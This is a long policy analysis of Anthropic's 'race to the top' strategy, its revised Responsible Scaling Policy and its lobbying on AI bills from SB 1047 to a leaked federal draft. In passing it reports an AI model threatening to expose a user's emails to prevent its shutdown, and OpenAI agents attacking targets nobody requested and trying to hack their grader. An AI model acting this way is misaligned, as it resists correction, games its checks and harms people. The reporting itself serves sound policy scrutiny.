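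Amodei left out what may have been a better example. Earlier in the autumn he had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and they had started by November. They can see how Anthropic uses its unreleased models, which no customer or regulator normally can. The company gives up some secrecy in return for scrutiny of the risk his list mostly misses, although access alone doesn't let the evaluators stop anything.

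In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also proposed legal speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and said the company had taken first steps towards following his proposals voluntarily. If Anthropic held back its research under such a limit while a competitor caught up, that would be better evidence that it puts safety first than any of the nine decisions he listed in October.

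## Does the "race to the top" strategy work?

The strategy works fairly well for precautions that place little burden on a company, such as publishing a safety policy, and it works best where legislators have made those precautions compulsory. It has worked badly for the most burdensome precaution, slowing down. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, arguing that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe. By September, Amodei wanted governments to help slow the whole industry.

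### From one careful company to a careful industry

Each step of the strategy is meant to lead to the next. Anthropic builds models good enough to compete with the best, takes precautions its competitors don't, and still makes money, which shows that the precautions are affordable. Job candidates, customers and journalists ask the competitors why they don't do the same, and some competitors start to. A government can compel the rest, and legislators find that easier when a successful company already complies. In the end every company's models are less dangerous, including those of companies that never cared much about safety.

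Anthropic has pursued this idea since at least September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a post about the third version, Anthropic (2026) listed "a race to the top" among the policy's original purposes. The company had hoped that other developers would introduce similar policies, which would become voluntary standards and eventually shape the law.

In his October reply to Calvin, Amodei added that the strategy works far better for a company at the frontier, which he said he had "learned repeatedly". He wrote in a footnote to his November essay that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, so Constantin's report that he said it works only at the frontier is too strong. If Anthropic could have much the same influence from third place, it would have less reason to build the most powerful models in the world.

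In the November essay, Amodei also admits the strategy's main drawback, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He insists that the strategy doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But a competitor that sees Anthropic pull ahead will probably hurry regardless of Anthropic's intentions.

### When a rival copies and when it undercuts

An invented example shows what the chain depends on. Larch and Flint are the only two makers of frontier models, and each earns $10 billion a year. Larch considers testing every new model for two extra months, at a cost of $2 billion a year. If Flint doesn't do the same, its models come out sooner and it takes $3 billion of Larch's earnings. Some customers prefer a tested model, though, and move their business the other way. If they are worth $1 billion, the yearly earnings are

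Larch: 10 − 2 − 3 + 1 = $6 billion

Flint: 10 + 3 − 1 = $12 billion

If Flint copied Larch, neither would have an advantage and each would earn $10 billion − $2 billion = $8 billion. Flint prefers $12 billion, so it doesn't copy. Larch would earn $10 billion if it dropped the tests, so its managers will be tempted to drop them.

Now suppose that the customers who prefer a tested model are worth $6 billion. If only Larch tests, it earns $11 billion and Flint earns $7 billion, so Flint does better by testing too. Flint will copy Larch whenever those customers are worth more than the cost of the tests plus the gain from releasing early, which together come to $5 billion here.

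| Situation (earnings in billions of dollars) | Larch, testing alone | Flint, not copying | Flint, copying | Flint's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race, cautious customers worth 1 | 6 | 12 | 8 | Undercut |
| Close race, cautious customers worth 6 | 11 | 7 | 8 | Copy |
| Close race, cautious customers worth 3 | 8 | 10 | 8 | Undercut |
| Larch has a long lead, cautious customers worth 3 | 11 | 7 | 8 | Copy |
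| Close race, cautious customers worth 1, and a fine of 5 for skipping the tests | 6 | 7 | 8 | Copy |

A long lead helps because Larch can finish its tests and still release before Flint, which then gains nothing by skipping them. This is the best argument for Amodei's view that leading makes the strategy stronger. But a lead isn't enough by itself, because if cautious customers were worth only $1 billion, Flint would earn $9 billion without the tests and $8 billion with them.

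A law can make companies take a precaution when customers don't care about it. It also raises Larch's earnings from $6 billion to $8 billion, because Flint no longer undercuts it. A company that already takes a precaution therefore has a commercial reason to want everyone else to take it too.

Customers are an unreliable source of pressure in any case. Most victims of an AI-assisted epidemic would not have chosen the model that helped cause it. Larch and Flint also both earn less when both test than when neither does, so each has some reason to tell the public the tests are unnecessary. The example leaves out staff, who may matter more than customers because top researchers are few and can choose their employer.

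If the example is roughly right, cheap and quick precautions should spread while slow ones don't. That is close to what has happened.

### What competitors copied

Safety policies spread quickly. OpenAI published one in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, counts 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted such frameworks. According to Anthropic, some competitors have built filters similar to its own to block bioweapons questions. These filters are better evidence that the strategy works than published policies are, because running a filter costs money and annoys some customers.

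California, New York and the European Union now expect large developers to write safety frameworks. These laws and codes are the strategy's clearest success, since a company can't quietly drop a legal duty when it becomes inconvenient. But writing a framework takes little effort, and California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is enough to make a company publish one. The fine is too small to make a company delay a model worth billions.

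The evidence from long model reports and staged releases is weaker, because Anthropic didn't start either practice. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before Anthropic published a comparable document for Claude 2. Amodei was one of OpenAI's research leaders in 2019, so he can claim some credit for the GPT-2 release, but that release doesn't show that a separate company was necessary.

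A competitor has recently held back a model at some cost to itself. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which did poorly in internal safety tests. Anthropic's delay of Mythos may have made that decision easier to explain to investors. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and that attack is a more likely reason for its caution than anything Anthropic did.

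### Would they have acted anyway?

Anthropic published its policy when several governments were asking AI companies to do the same. In July 2023 the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Google. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for severe risks, and several of them, including Meta, did so just before the following summit in early 2025. The idea wasn't Anthropic's alone, since the evaluation group now called METR was also promoting responsible scaling policies in 2023.

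The companies that adopted a framework after Seoul had publicly promised governments that they would, which explains their behaviour at least as well as Anthropic's example does. Anthropic more plausibly influenced the frameworks' content, because it had a working document when officials and competitors needed one. Many later frameworks share that document's basic design, in which a dangerous ability triggers stronger safeguards. Anthropic probably made the frameworks arrive sooner and look more alike, but nobody has shown that they wouldn't exist without it.

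Amodei offers a different kind of evidence. He asks new employees to tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, and he wrote in November that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in a practice once a few candidates have named it as their reason. He is well placed to hear about such conversations, but he named no company or practice in that passage, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it.

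Better evidence would be a burdensome practice that Anthropic started without any government request and that a competitor soon adopted. Embedded evaluators could have provided that evidence. Anthropic committed to them on its own in September 2026, but the White House then urged the whole industry to take similar steps in its accord on superintelligence. If OpenAI or Google now admits evaluators on the same terms, it will be hard to tell whether it is following Anthropic or the White House.

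### The promise to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy originally rested on conditional promises. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would need better filters and better protection against theft before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind.

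The threat of a pause was meant to influence people inside Anthropic as well as outside it. Staff who wanted to build the next model had to make sure the safeguards were ready. Anthropic considers this internal pressure a success and says it led the company to introduce filters with the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

The promise always had an exception, which Anthropic later widened. As Williams and Freund explain, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed one of the danger thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception to its own framework in April 2025. That doesn't prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic, but companies can follow each other in loosening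 safeguards as well as in strengthening them.

Anthropic also changed its security requirements shortly before it had to meet them. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating the ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections. Stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop most state-backed hackers, are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

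The company gave several reasons. If it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Its tests had also proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Washington had also become less interested in regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

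An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

It is as if Larch, in the invented example, gave up its tests because Flint might undercut it. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise without having paused, because it expected a careless competitor to take over if it did. So nobody found out whether a real pause would have led others to follow or persuaded a government to act.

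### What remains of the promise

An appendix to the new policy describes when Anthropic would still delay a model. The rules apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that *all* those that have such a model, or soon will, can show they have contained catastrophic risk.

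The most likely case falls between these two and is a close race in which at least one company is careless. The appendix requires no delay in that case. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the duty to match the careful ones, which is the opposite of what a race to the top should do.

One rule in the appendix fits the strategy well. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. If every large developer made this promise, a good, inexpensive safeguard invented by one of them would soon protect all of their users, but an expensive one would still protect only the inventor's users.

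### Can transparency replace a pause?

Amodei told Calvin that the changes provided necessary flexibility. Anthropic also argues that it has replaced a promise it might not have kept with more transparency and outside review. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. Every three to six months, it also publishes a risk report, which must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. If the report relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, it must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission.

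Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later accepted it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep its promise and pause, which it believed would make it lose its influence. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to understate the added danger. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment nobody would follow.

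The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because saying so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Now it can admit that a model is dangerous without having to stop. That should make the reports more truthful, but the admission has fewer consequences. As Williams and Freund point out, a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies release won't alarm people the way a pause would have.

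The February policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model *and* leaves out so much that readers can't judge the risk for themselves. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish criticism, but they can't stop Anthropic from going ahead. The chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision. Ordinary staff with the usual clearance see the full report and can object if the public version misleads, which is a useful check.

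The wider damage was to trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every AI company's safety promises worthless. This hurts the strategy more than it would hurt an ordinary business, because competitors won't feel pressure to match a promise they expect Anthropic to abandon. Anthropic then issued three further versions of the policy, on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May. Outsiders can't rely much on a policy that the company revises this often, though frequent revision makes sense in a fast-moving field.

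Williams and Freund also conclude that if being careful alone would put Anthropic at too great a disadvantage, then by its own logic it should press hard for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic's argument in February made the weak draft bill that leaked in October much harder to defend.

### Does a careful competitor make everyone hurry?

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, months before ChatGPT, but didn't release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race began anyway. Amodei's supporters can fairly say that restraint by one company achieved little and left the lead to another company. But Anthropic has since helped to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes it as winning the race and "beating OpenAI at its own game".

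The harm this does depends on how competitors respond. A company that thinks it has six months before Anthropic's next model will test its own model differently from one that thinks it has two months. Joe Benton, who worked on safety at Anthropic until late August, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company, including Anthropic, to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. Benton thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic had no incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

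Whether the strategy helps overall therefore depends on two quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose that the practices competitors copied from Anthropic cut the risk of a disaster by 10%, and that the extra hurry raised it by some other percentage. The two cancel out when the increase is about 11%:

0.90 × 1.11 ≈ 1.00

A modest speedup could thus undo a modest improvement in safety. Amodei answers that other companies and authoritarian states would build powerful AI without Anthropic, so the hurry would exist anyway. He is probably right about most of it. But if Anthropic has a large influence on how its competitors behave, it is hard to argue that it has almost none on how fast they move.

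### Bengio's advice to leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, thinks people inside the companies are fooling themselves. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, tells researchers who put safety first that "it is time for you to leave". He argues that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with their employers' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that a company must win because only it would use the technology morally, since he thinks none of them is ready to build it safely. He also doesn't expect sufficient regulation in time.

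Much of the essay is about self-deception. Bengio writes that he spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He quotes Jacob Coxon's description of colleagues at Anthropic who accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. He argues that the chief executives behave in much the same way. Two weeks earlier, he said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but "say they are locked in a race".

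Amodei generally answers that the danger depends on who builds the technology and how, so a careful company with good safety researchers makes a disaster less likely. If those researchers all resigned, Anthropic and its competitors would carry on with people who worried less. Bengio grants that there are "real reasons" to stay, especially employees' access to information and resources that outsiders lack.

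The two men disagree about what gives researchers their power. Amodei argues that companies compete on safety partly because good candidates care about it. If everyone who cared refused to work for any frontier company, that pressure would disappear, because no company could win those people by behaving better. But candidates who will always join the least bad company don't exert much pressure either. Researchers would probably have more influence if they said in advance what would make them resign, such as Anthropic automating its research without outside checks, and then resigned if it happened.

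Benton avoided part of the dilemma by leaving for a job at METR, which Amodei has named as a suitable employer for embedded evaluators. Such an evaluator can look inside several companies and doesn't depend on any one of them winning. Bengio would like some of these researchers to join LawZero, the non-profit he runs in Montreal, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million. That gives him an interest in the outcome, though a much smaller one than that of someone who owns shares in a frontier company.

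### Can only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Another objection would apply even if everyone at Anthropic had the best intentions. Frontier models cost so much that a developer needs continual support from investors and from the companies that supply its computers. These backers want a return, and if one developer gives up too much revenue for safety, they can back another. On this view, competition removes companies that put anything ahead of profit, and a company's charter or trust survives only until it interferes with profit. The usual example is OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, and he was back in charge within five days.

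Amodei replies that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead many times and has still reached the front of the field. The Pentagon dispute is a good counterexample to the absolute form of the objection. Safety and profit also don't always conflict, because businesses pay for models that behave reliably.

A weaker version of the objection still holds, because Anthropic made its sacrifices while it was growing very fast. If it can make them only while it is winning, its managers have a defensible reason to put winning first nearly every time. Karpf notes that the company was preparing for its stock listing by telling investors about possible revenue of $30 trillion. Shareholders who buy on that basis may not tolerate a long delay.

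Amodei has come close to making this argument himself. In January 2026 he published an essay on the dangers of AI. Its thesis, as Quartz summarised it, was that the prize is so great that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. If that is right, Anthropic can't be trusted to slow it down either.

### The call to slow down

In mid-September, Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). One reason was that AI had been helping to build its own successors since about the summer, and progress had sped up sharply. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could do hundreds of billions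 of dollars of damage.

Amodei had rejected earlier calls for a pause. He wrote that extra time would have been of little use in 2023 because the models were too simple to teach anyone much about controlling advanced AI. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because current models deceive, cheat and act on their own, so researchers can learn from them, and he argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger. He still opposed a complete halt.

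Amodei's plan had three parts. Each company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of AI progress, with help from their governments. Those governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the promised access as permanent. That access goes well beyond the outside review in the February policy, because evaluators no longer have to wait for a report that meets two narrow conditions, and it is Amodei's best answer to critics of that policy.

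Amodei presented the plan as another attempt to start a race to the top, and the offer to evaluators fits that description. Anthropic went first with a step that didn't put it at too great a disadvantage, and asked others to match it. The proposed slowdown fits much less well, because Anthropic has not offered to slow down first and rely on its example, and Amodei expects the limits on speed to require coordination. So he accepts that example won't be enough for the precaution he now considers most urgent. He also reflected poorly on the strategy's record on candour when he said, in an interview that CBS News published on 13 September, that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI.

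Karpf questioned whether Amodei should have any special say, since his company was ahead and a slowdown might help it stay there. Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably, but Karpf didn't think AI companies should police themselves. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and pointed out that regulation can change what the market rewards. Amodei was also asking for government involvement, so they disagree mainly about how much influence Anthropic should have over the rules.

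There is some tension between the September call and Anthropic's own policy. Even if the company is as far ahead as its admirers believe, the policy's appendix on competitors doesn't oblige it to slow down just for being ahead today. For the obligation to apply, Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a highly capable model, which it is unlikely to have in an industry this secretive. Embedded evaluators at every company could supply better evidence of who is ahead and who is being careful.

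Competition law remains an obstacle. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and Benton thinks companies that agreed to hold back together would currently risk antitrust liability. A government could remove that obstacle with a narrow exemption for agreements on safety testing and the pace of development, provided it supervised them and kept prices out of the discussion. OpenAI and Anthropic could then each promise to slow down if the other did, with evaluators in both companies to check, so neither would have to trust the other to follow its example.

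## How has Anthropic acted on AI legislation since 2024?

Anthropic has supported some regulation of its own industry since 2024, and has publicly asked for stricter rules each year. But on particular bills, it has often tried to limit the government's power to act against a company before harm occurs. Political constraints explain much of this in 2024 and 2025, but not the leaked draft, which was weaker on several points than the framework Anthropic had published in June.

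### SB 1047 and enforcement before harm

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024, and Encode, where Calvin now works, was one of its sponsoring groups. The bill would have required developers of very large models to write a safety plan giving "reasonable assurance" that a model didn't pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a company wrote a grossly inadequate plan, the state attorney general could have sued before anyone was hurt, and a court could have ordered the company to shut down or delete the model. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have helped oversee the rules.

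In July 2024 Anthropic sent a California legislator a seven-page letter of proposed amendments. Its main request was to replace "pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence, so that the state would hold a company responsible if its model caused a catastrophe instead of judging its precautions in advance. Anthropic argued that the dangers were still hypothetical and that companies were still working out the best precautions. It also wanted to drop the Frontier Model Division and narrow the protection for employees who took safety concerns to the attorney general.

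Deterrence works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose that a developer worth $5 billion runs a one in 1,000 chance of causing $400 billion of damage:

$400 billion ÷ 1,000 = $400 million in expected damage

$5 billion ÷ 1,000 = $5 million in expected payments

A company that considered only its own losses would spend up to $5 million to remove a risk that costs society $400 million. Enforcement before harm is meant to close that gap, which makes it the part of the bill best suited to catastrophes, and Anthropic's main amendment would have removed it.

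Wiener accepted many of the requests in August. The amended bill had no Frontier Model Division, and the attorney general could seek penalties only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent risk to public safety. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said he wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size, whether or not they were used in risky settings.

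In the December 2026 post, which 凤凰网 printed in full, Amodei called SB 1047 a formative experience. He said he had spent many hours a day on it for several weeks, sketched several alternative designs for the bill and written most of the amendment letter himself. Anthropic also tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition and, by his account, nearly succeeded, but the companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. He also phoned the governor to repeat Anthropic's position. He put far less effort into the 2026 draft, which he never read.

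### Could the original bill have become law?

Amodei wrote that he was fairly sure the original SB 1047 could never have become law. Every large AI company hated it, and he thought a governor would almost certainly veto such a bill unless at least one of them was neutral. He didn't count Anthropic, which had about 500 employees at the time, as a large company.

The veto supports him, since Newsom rejected the weaker bill and would hardly have signed the stronger one. But it also shows that the compromise failed, because supporters of the original bill had given up enforcement before harm occurred and still got no law. Newsom issued the veto even though Anthropic had obtained most of what it wanted and Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, had publicly backed the amended bill.

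Those supporters had reasons to think they were closer to success than Amodei allows. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by wide margins, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Newsom to sign it. After the veto, Wiener argued that the debate itself had advanced AI safety. Later events partly support him, because the vetoed bill helped lead to SB 53, a more moderate bill that passed. Newsom responded to the controversy by convening a group of experts, and when Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it praised the group's "trust but verify" approach and said the new bill put it into practice.

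Amodei also thinks safety advocates unintentionally helped create the anti-regulation coalition that shaped AI politics in 2025 and 2026, by pushing too strong a bill and making the argument too partisan on social media. This claim is harder to test, but the timing is consistent with it, because opponents of state regulation became much better organised after SB 1047.

Some members of the coalition opposed AI regulation before SB 1047 existed. In October 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto against slowing AI down. The coalition also attacked modest proposals. President Trump's AI adviser accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for supporting disclosure laws. SB 1047 may have helped the coalition raise money and find allies, but companies and investors with billions of dollars at stake would probably have organised against state regulation eventually.

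Amodei's account also leaves out part of Anthropic's motive. In December he explained the company's position mainly by which legislation could pass. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had given a different reason. He wrote that he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because rules written before anyone understands a danger can create useless work and miss the real risks. He said Anthropic had seen this with its own Responsible Scaling Policy, where requirements that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort.

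That is a reasonable objection, and it fits the July 2024 letter better than the December account does. Anthropic asked legislators to remove enforcement before harm occurs, partly because it thought the idea was premature, rather than reluctantly giving it up to win votes.

### The ten-year freeze

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed the freeze in a New York Times essay on 5 June, while the Senate was considering it. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he argued AI was moving too fast for a ten-year ban and described a test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to reveal a user's private emails unless the user cancelled a plan to shut it down. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

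Anthropic opposed a freeze on state AI regulation, even though the Trump administration supported the freeze and it would have spared every AI company from state rules. This is one of the clearest cases of Anthropic opposing a measure that would have saved it trouble. Amodei wrote in December 2026 that the company had put considerable resources into fighting several attempts at a freeze, mostly in private.

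Amodei didn't oppose preemption in principle, though. He wanted Congress to require developers of the most capable models to publish their testing methods, precautions and release criteria. Under his proposal, states could pass narrow disclosure laws until a national standard replaced them. So in June 2025, Anthropic would have accepted a federal disclosure law that replaced state laws on the same subject.

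### SB 53 and the stronger version

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. By then, other companies had helped weaken the bill. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. In the last days before the final vote, legislators also removed a requirement for outside audits.

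Amodei rejects the criticism that Anthropic settled for a watered-down law. According to his December post, the company had worked on a stronger draft that became one of the sources for the bill. Wiener then had to compromise so that at least one large AI company besides Anthropic would be neutral. Amodei had concluded from SB 1047 that a bill needed this neutrality. The governor, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed the new bill.

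The post doesn't describe the stronger draft, so readers can't tell how much stronger it was or which provisions Anthropic fought to keep. The endorsement, which gives some indication of what the company wanted at the time, listed three future improvements: a better way to decide which models to cover, more detail about companies' tests and safeguards, and power for regulators to update the rules. It didn't list the audits that legislators had just removed. Anthropic also criticised SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates" and said it would prefer federal regulation to a patchwork of state laws.

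Even so, Anthropic's support helped Wiener. He could cite a frontier developer that said it could accept the bill, which made it harder for the others to call it unworkable. Amodei said SB 53 was only a beginning, and Anthropic did later back stricter state bills.

### New York's RAISE Act

The dispute over the RAISE Act is harder to reconcile with Amodei's account. In June 2025, after the state legislature had passed the bill, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly said the company was concerned that the bill's definitions were too broad, that companies might not be able to correct a faulty plan before the state acted, and that 72 hours was too short a deadline for reporting incidents. He also warned that the state could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies".

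The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, called parts of this misleading. The bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, which excluded almost every small company. Bores added that courts usually save maximum fines for severe violations and that financial firms already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents. He thought letting companies correct violations before enforcement would make the law almost ineffective.

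Bores had the better argument about small companies, although a company can spend $100 million on training and still be small compared with Google. Clark's worry about vague definitions was more reasonable, because a company can't report every "safety incident" if it doesn't know what counts as one. Clark didn't ask Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill, though some of Anthropic's critics said the company was opposing it. He called his comments feedback and said there should ideally be a single national rule.

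Before signing the act in December 2025, Hochul secured amendments that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Amodei's June 2026 essay listed the act among the transparency laws that Anthropic had been "helping to pass". That may be accurate for the final version, but it is misleading about June 2025, when the legislature passed a stricter bill and Anthropic publicly argued against parts of it.

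### Lobbying and campaign money

Anthropic reported spending $720,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and a little over $3 million in 2025, compared with more than $26 million for Meta in 2025. These totals don't show what a company lobbied for, and the same lobbyists can argue for a strict bill in one office and a weaker clause in the next.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Amodei says Anthropic funded such groups to oppose Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million in 2025, much of it from Andreessen's firm and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife.

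Public First Action put more than $3 million behind Wiener's campaign for Nancy Pelosi's former seat in Congress, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). His opponents criticised the money. Wiener replied that the group supported him because he was the first legislator in the country to introduce and pass AI regulation.

This spending would be strange if Anthropic mainly wanted weak rules. Wiener wants a powerful federal AI regulator, mandatory testing and audits, and a kill switch. He opposes broad preemption, which Anthropic's draft included. The company could still benefit from having a grateful member of Congress, but it could have found many others whose views suited it better.

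Anthropic's record on state bills in 2026 also counts in its favour. Illinois enacted SB 315, which Amodei says Anthropic did much to bring about. The law requires independent audits, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026), a requirement that goes further than SB 53. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic also disagreed with Google and OpenAI over the Massachusetts evaluation proposal, which could set a new standard for AI regulation.

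### The June essay and framework

*Policy on the AI Exponential* explained why Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough. He wrote that it had been the right approach while the dangers were uncertain, because it would produce the evidence for better laws later. In his view, Mythos had ended that uncertainty for cyberattacks, and he expected biological risks to follow soon.

Amodei now proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airliners. They would need technical testing, and the government could block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. A public agency could do the testing, or the government could authorise and inspect private evaluators and hold them to set standards. Amodei also wrote that AI might later threaten humanity as a whole, which could require much stricter rules, but he didn't want to write those rules yet.

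On the same day, Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, which called for compulsory tests, outside evaluations, regular risk reports and fines that rise with a company's global revenue. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* estimated that the proposal would cover only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta. Amodei says that no other large AI company had yet supported audits with real power to block a release, and that nobody had pressed Anthropic to support them.

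Under the framework, Congress should override state law only if it created a federal system at least as strong as "the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, it should override state law only for the functions it had taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. Courts should resolve any doubt in favour of the states, and obeying the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

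This was a much stricter condition than the disclosure law Amodei would have accepted a year earlier. But under the June framework, a sufficiently strong federal law could still have overridden most of SB 53, whereas in November 2026 Amodei said that federal law should mainly be a floor.

### Does the leaked draft match the framework?

In October Anthropic presented the draft as a legislative version of this framework. In December Amodei went further and wrote that what Anthropic had advocated in every setting matched what it had published. The draft and the framework agree on some points, but the draft is weaker on most of the points critics cared about.

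| Subject | Framework, June 2026 | Draft, September 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^25 operations | The same | Match |
| Company size | $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or $1 billion in yearly research spending | $500 million in revenue for the upper tier | Mixed |
| Dangers that can lead to blocking | Four, including automated AI research | Three, without automated research | Weaker |
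| Evaluators | Published standards; licences, ratings and random assignment as options | Certify themselves; the company chooses and pays | Weaker |
| Grounds for blocking | A significant risk of catastrophe, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | An imminent risk above the trigger | Weaker |
| Who can block | Several options, including a court | A court | Match with one option |
| Fines | Rise with repeated violations and global revenue | Blank or in brackets | Unfinished |
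| Updating the rules | Yearly review of which companies to cover; possible wider rulemaking | No power to set standards for evaluators | Weaker |
| Overriding state law | Only for a federal system as strong as the framework | Overrides state rules on disclosure, incidents and evaluation | Condition not met |

The comparison between the draft and the framework on company size is mixed. The draft put some duties on every developer above the computing threshold, but its upper tier lacked the framework's spending test.

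The framework and the draft differ most on when the government could block a model. Under the framework's main approach, an agency could do so if a company's models posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards in place. It could also do so if the company had skipped its evaluation, hired an unqualified evaluator, or given the evaluator too little time or access. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's report, the draft would let the government block a model "only if" it posed an imminent risk above the trigger.

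Suppose an AI company refused to let its evaluator test its best model. Under the framework's approach, the agency could try to block the company's new releases until it cooperated, without having to prove that the model was dangerous. Under the draft, the company would face a fine of an unknown amount. The Commerce Department couldn't get a blocking order without evidence of an imminent disaster, and the company's refusal would have kept the department from getting that evidence.

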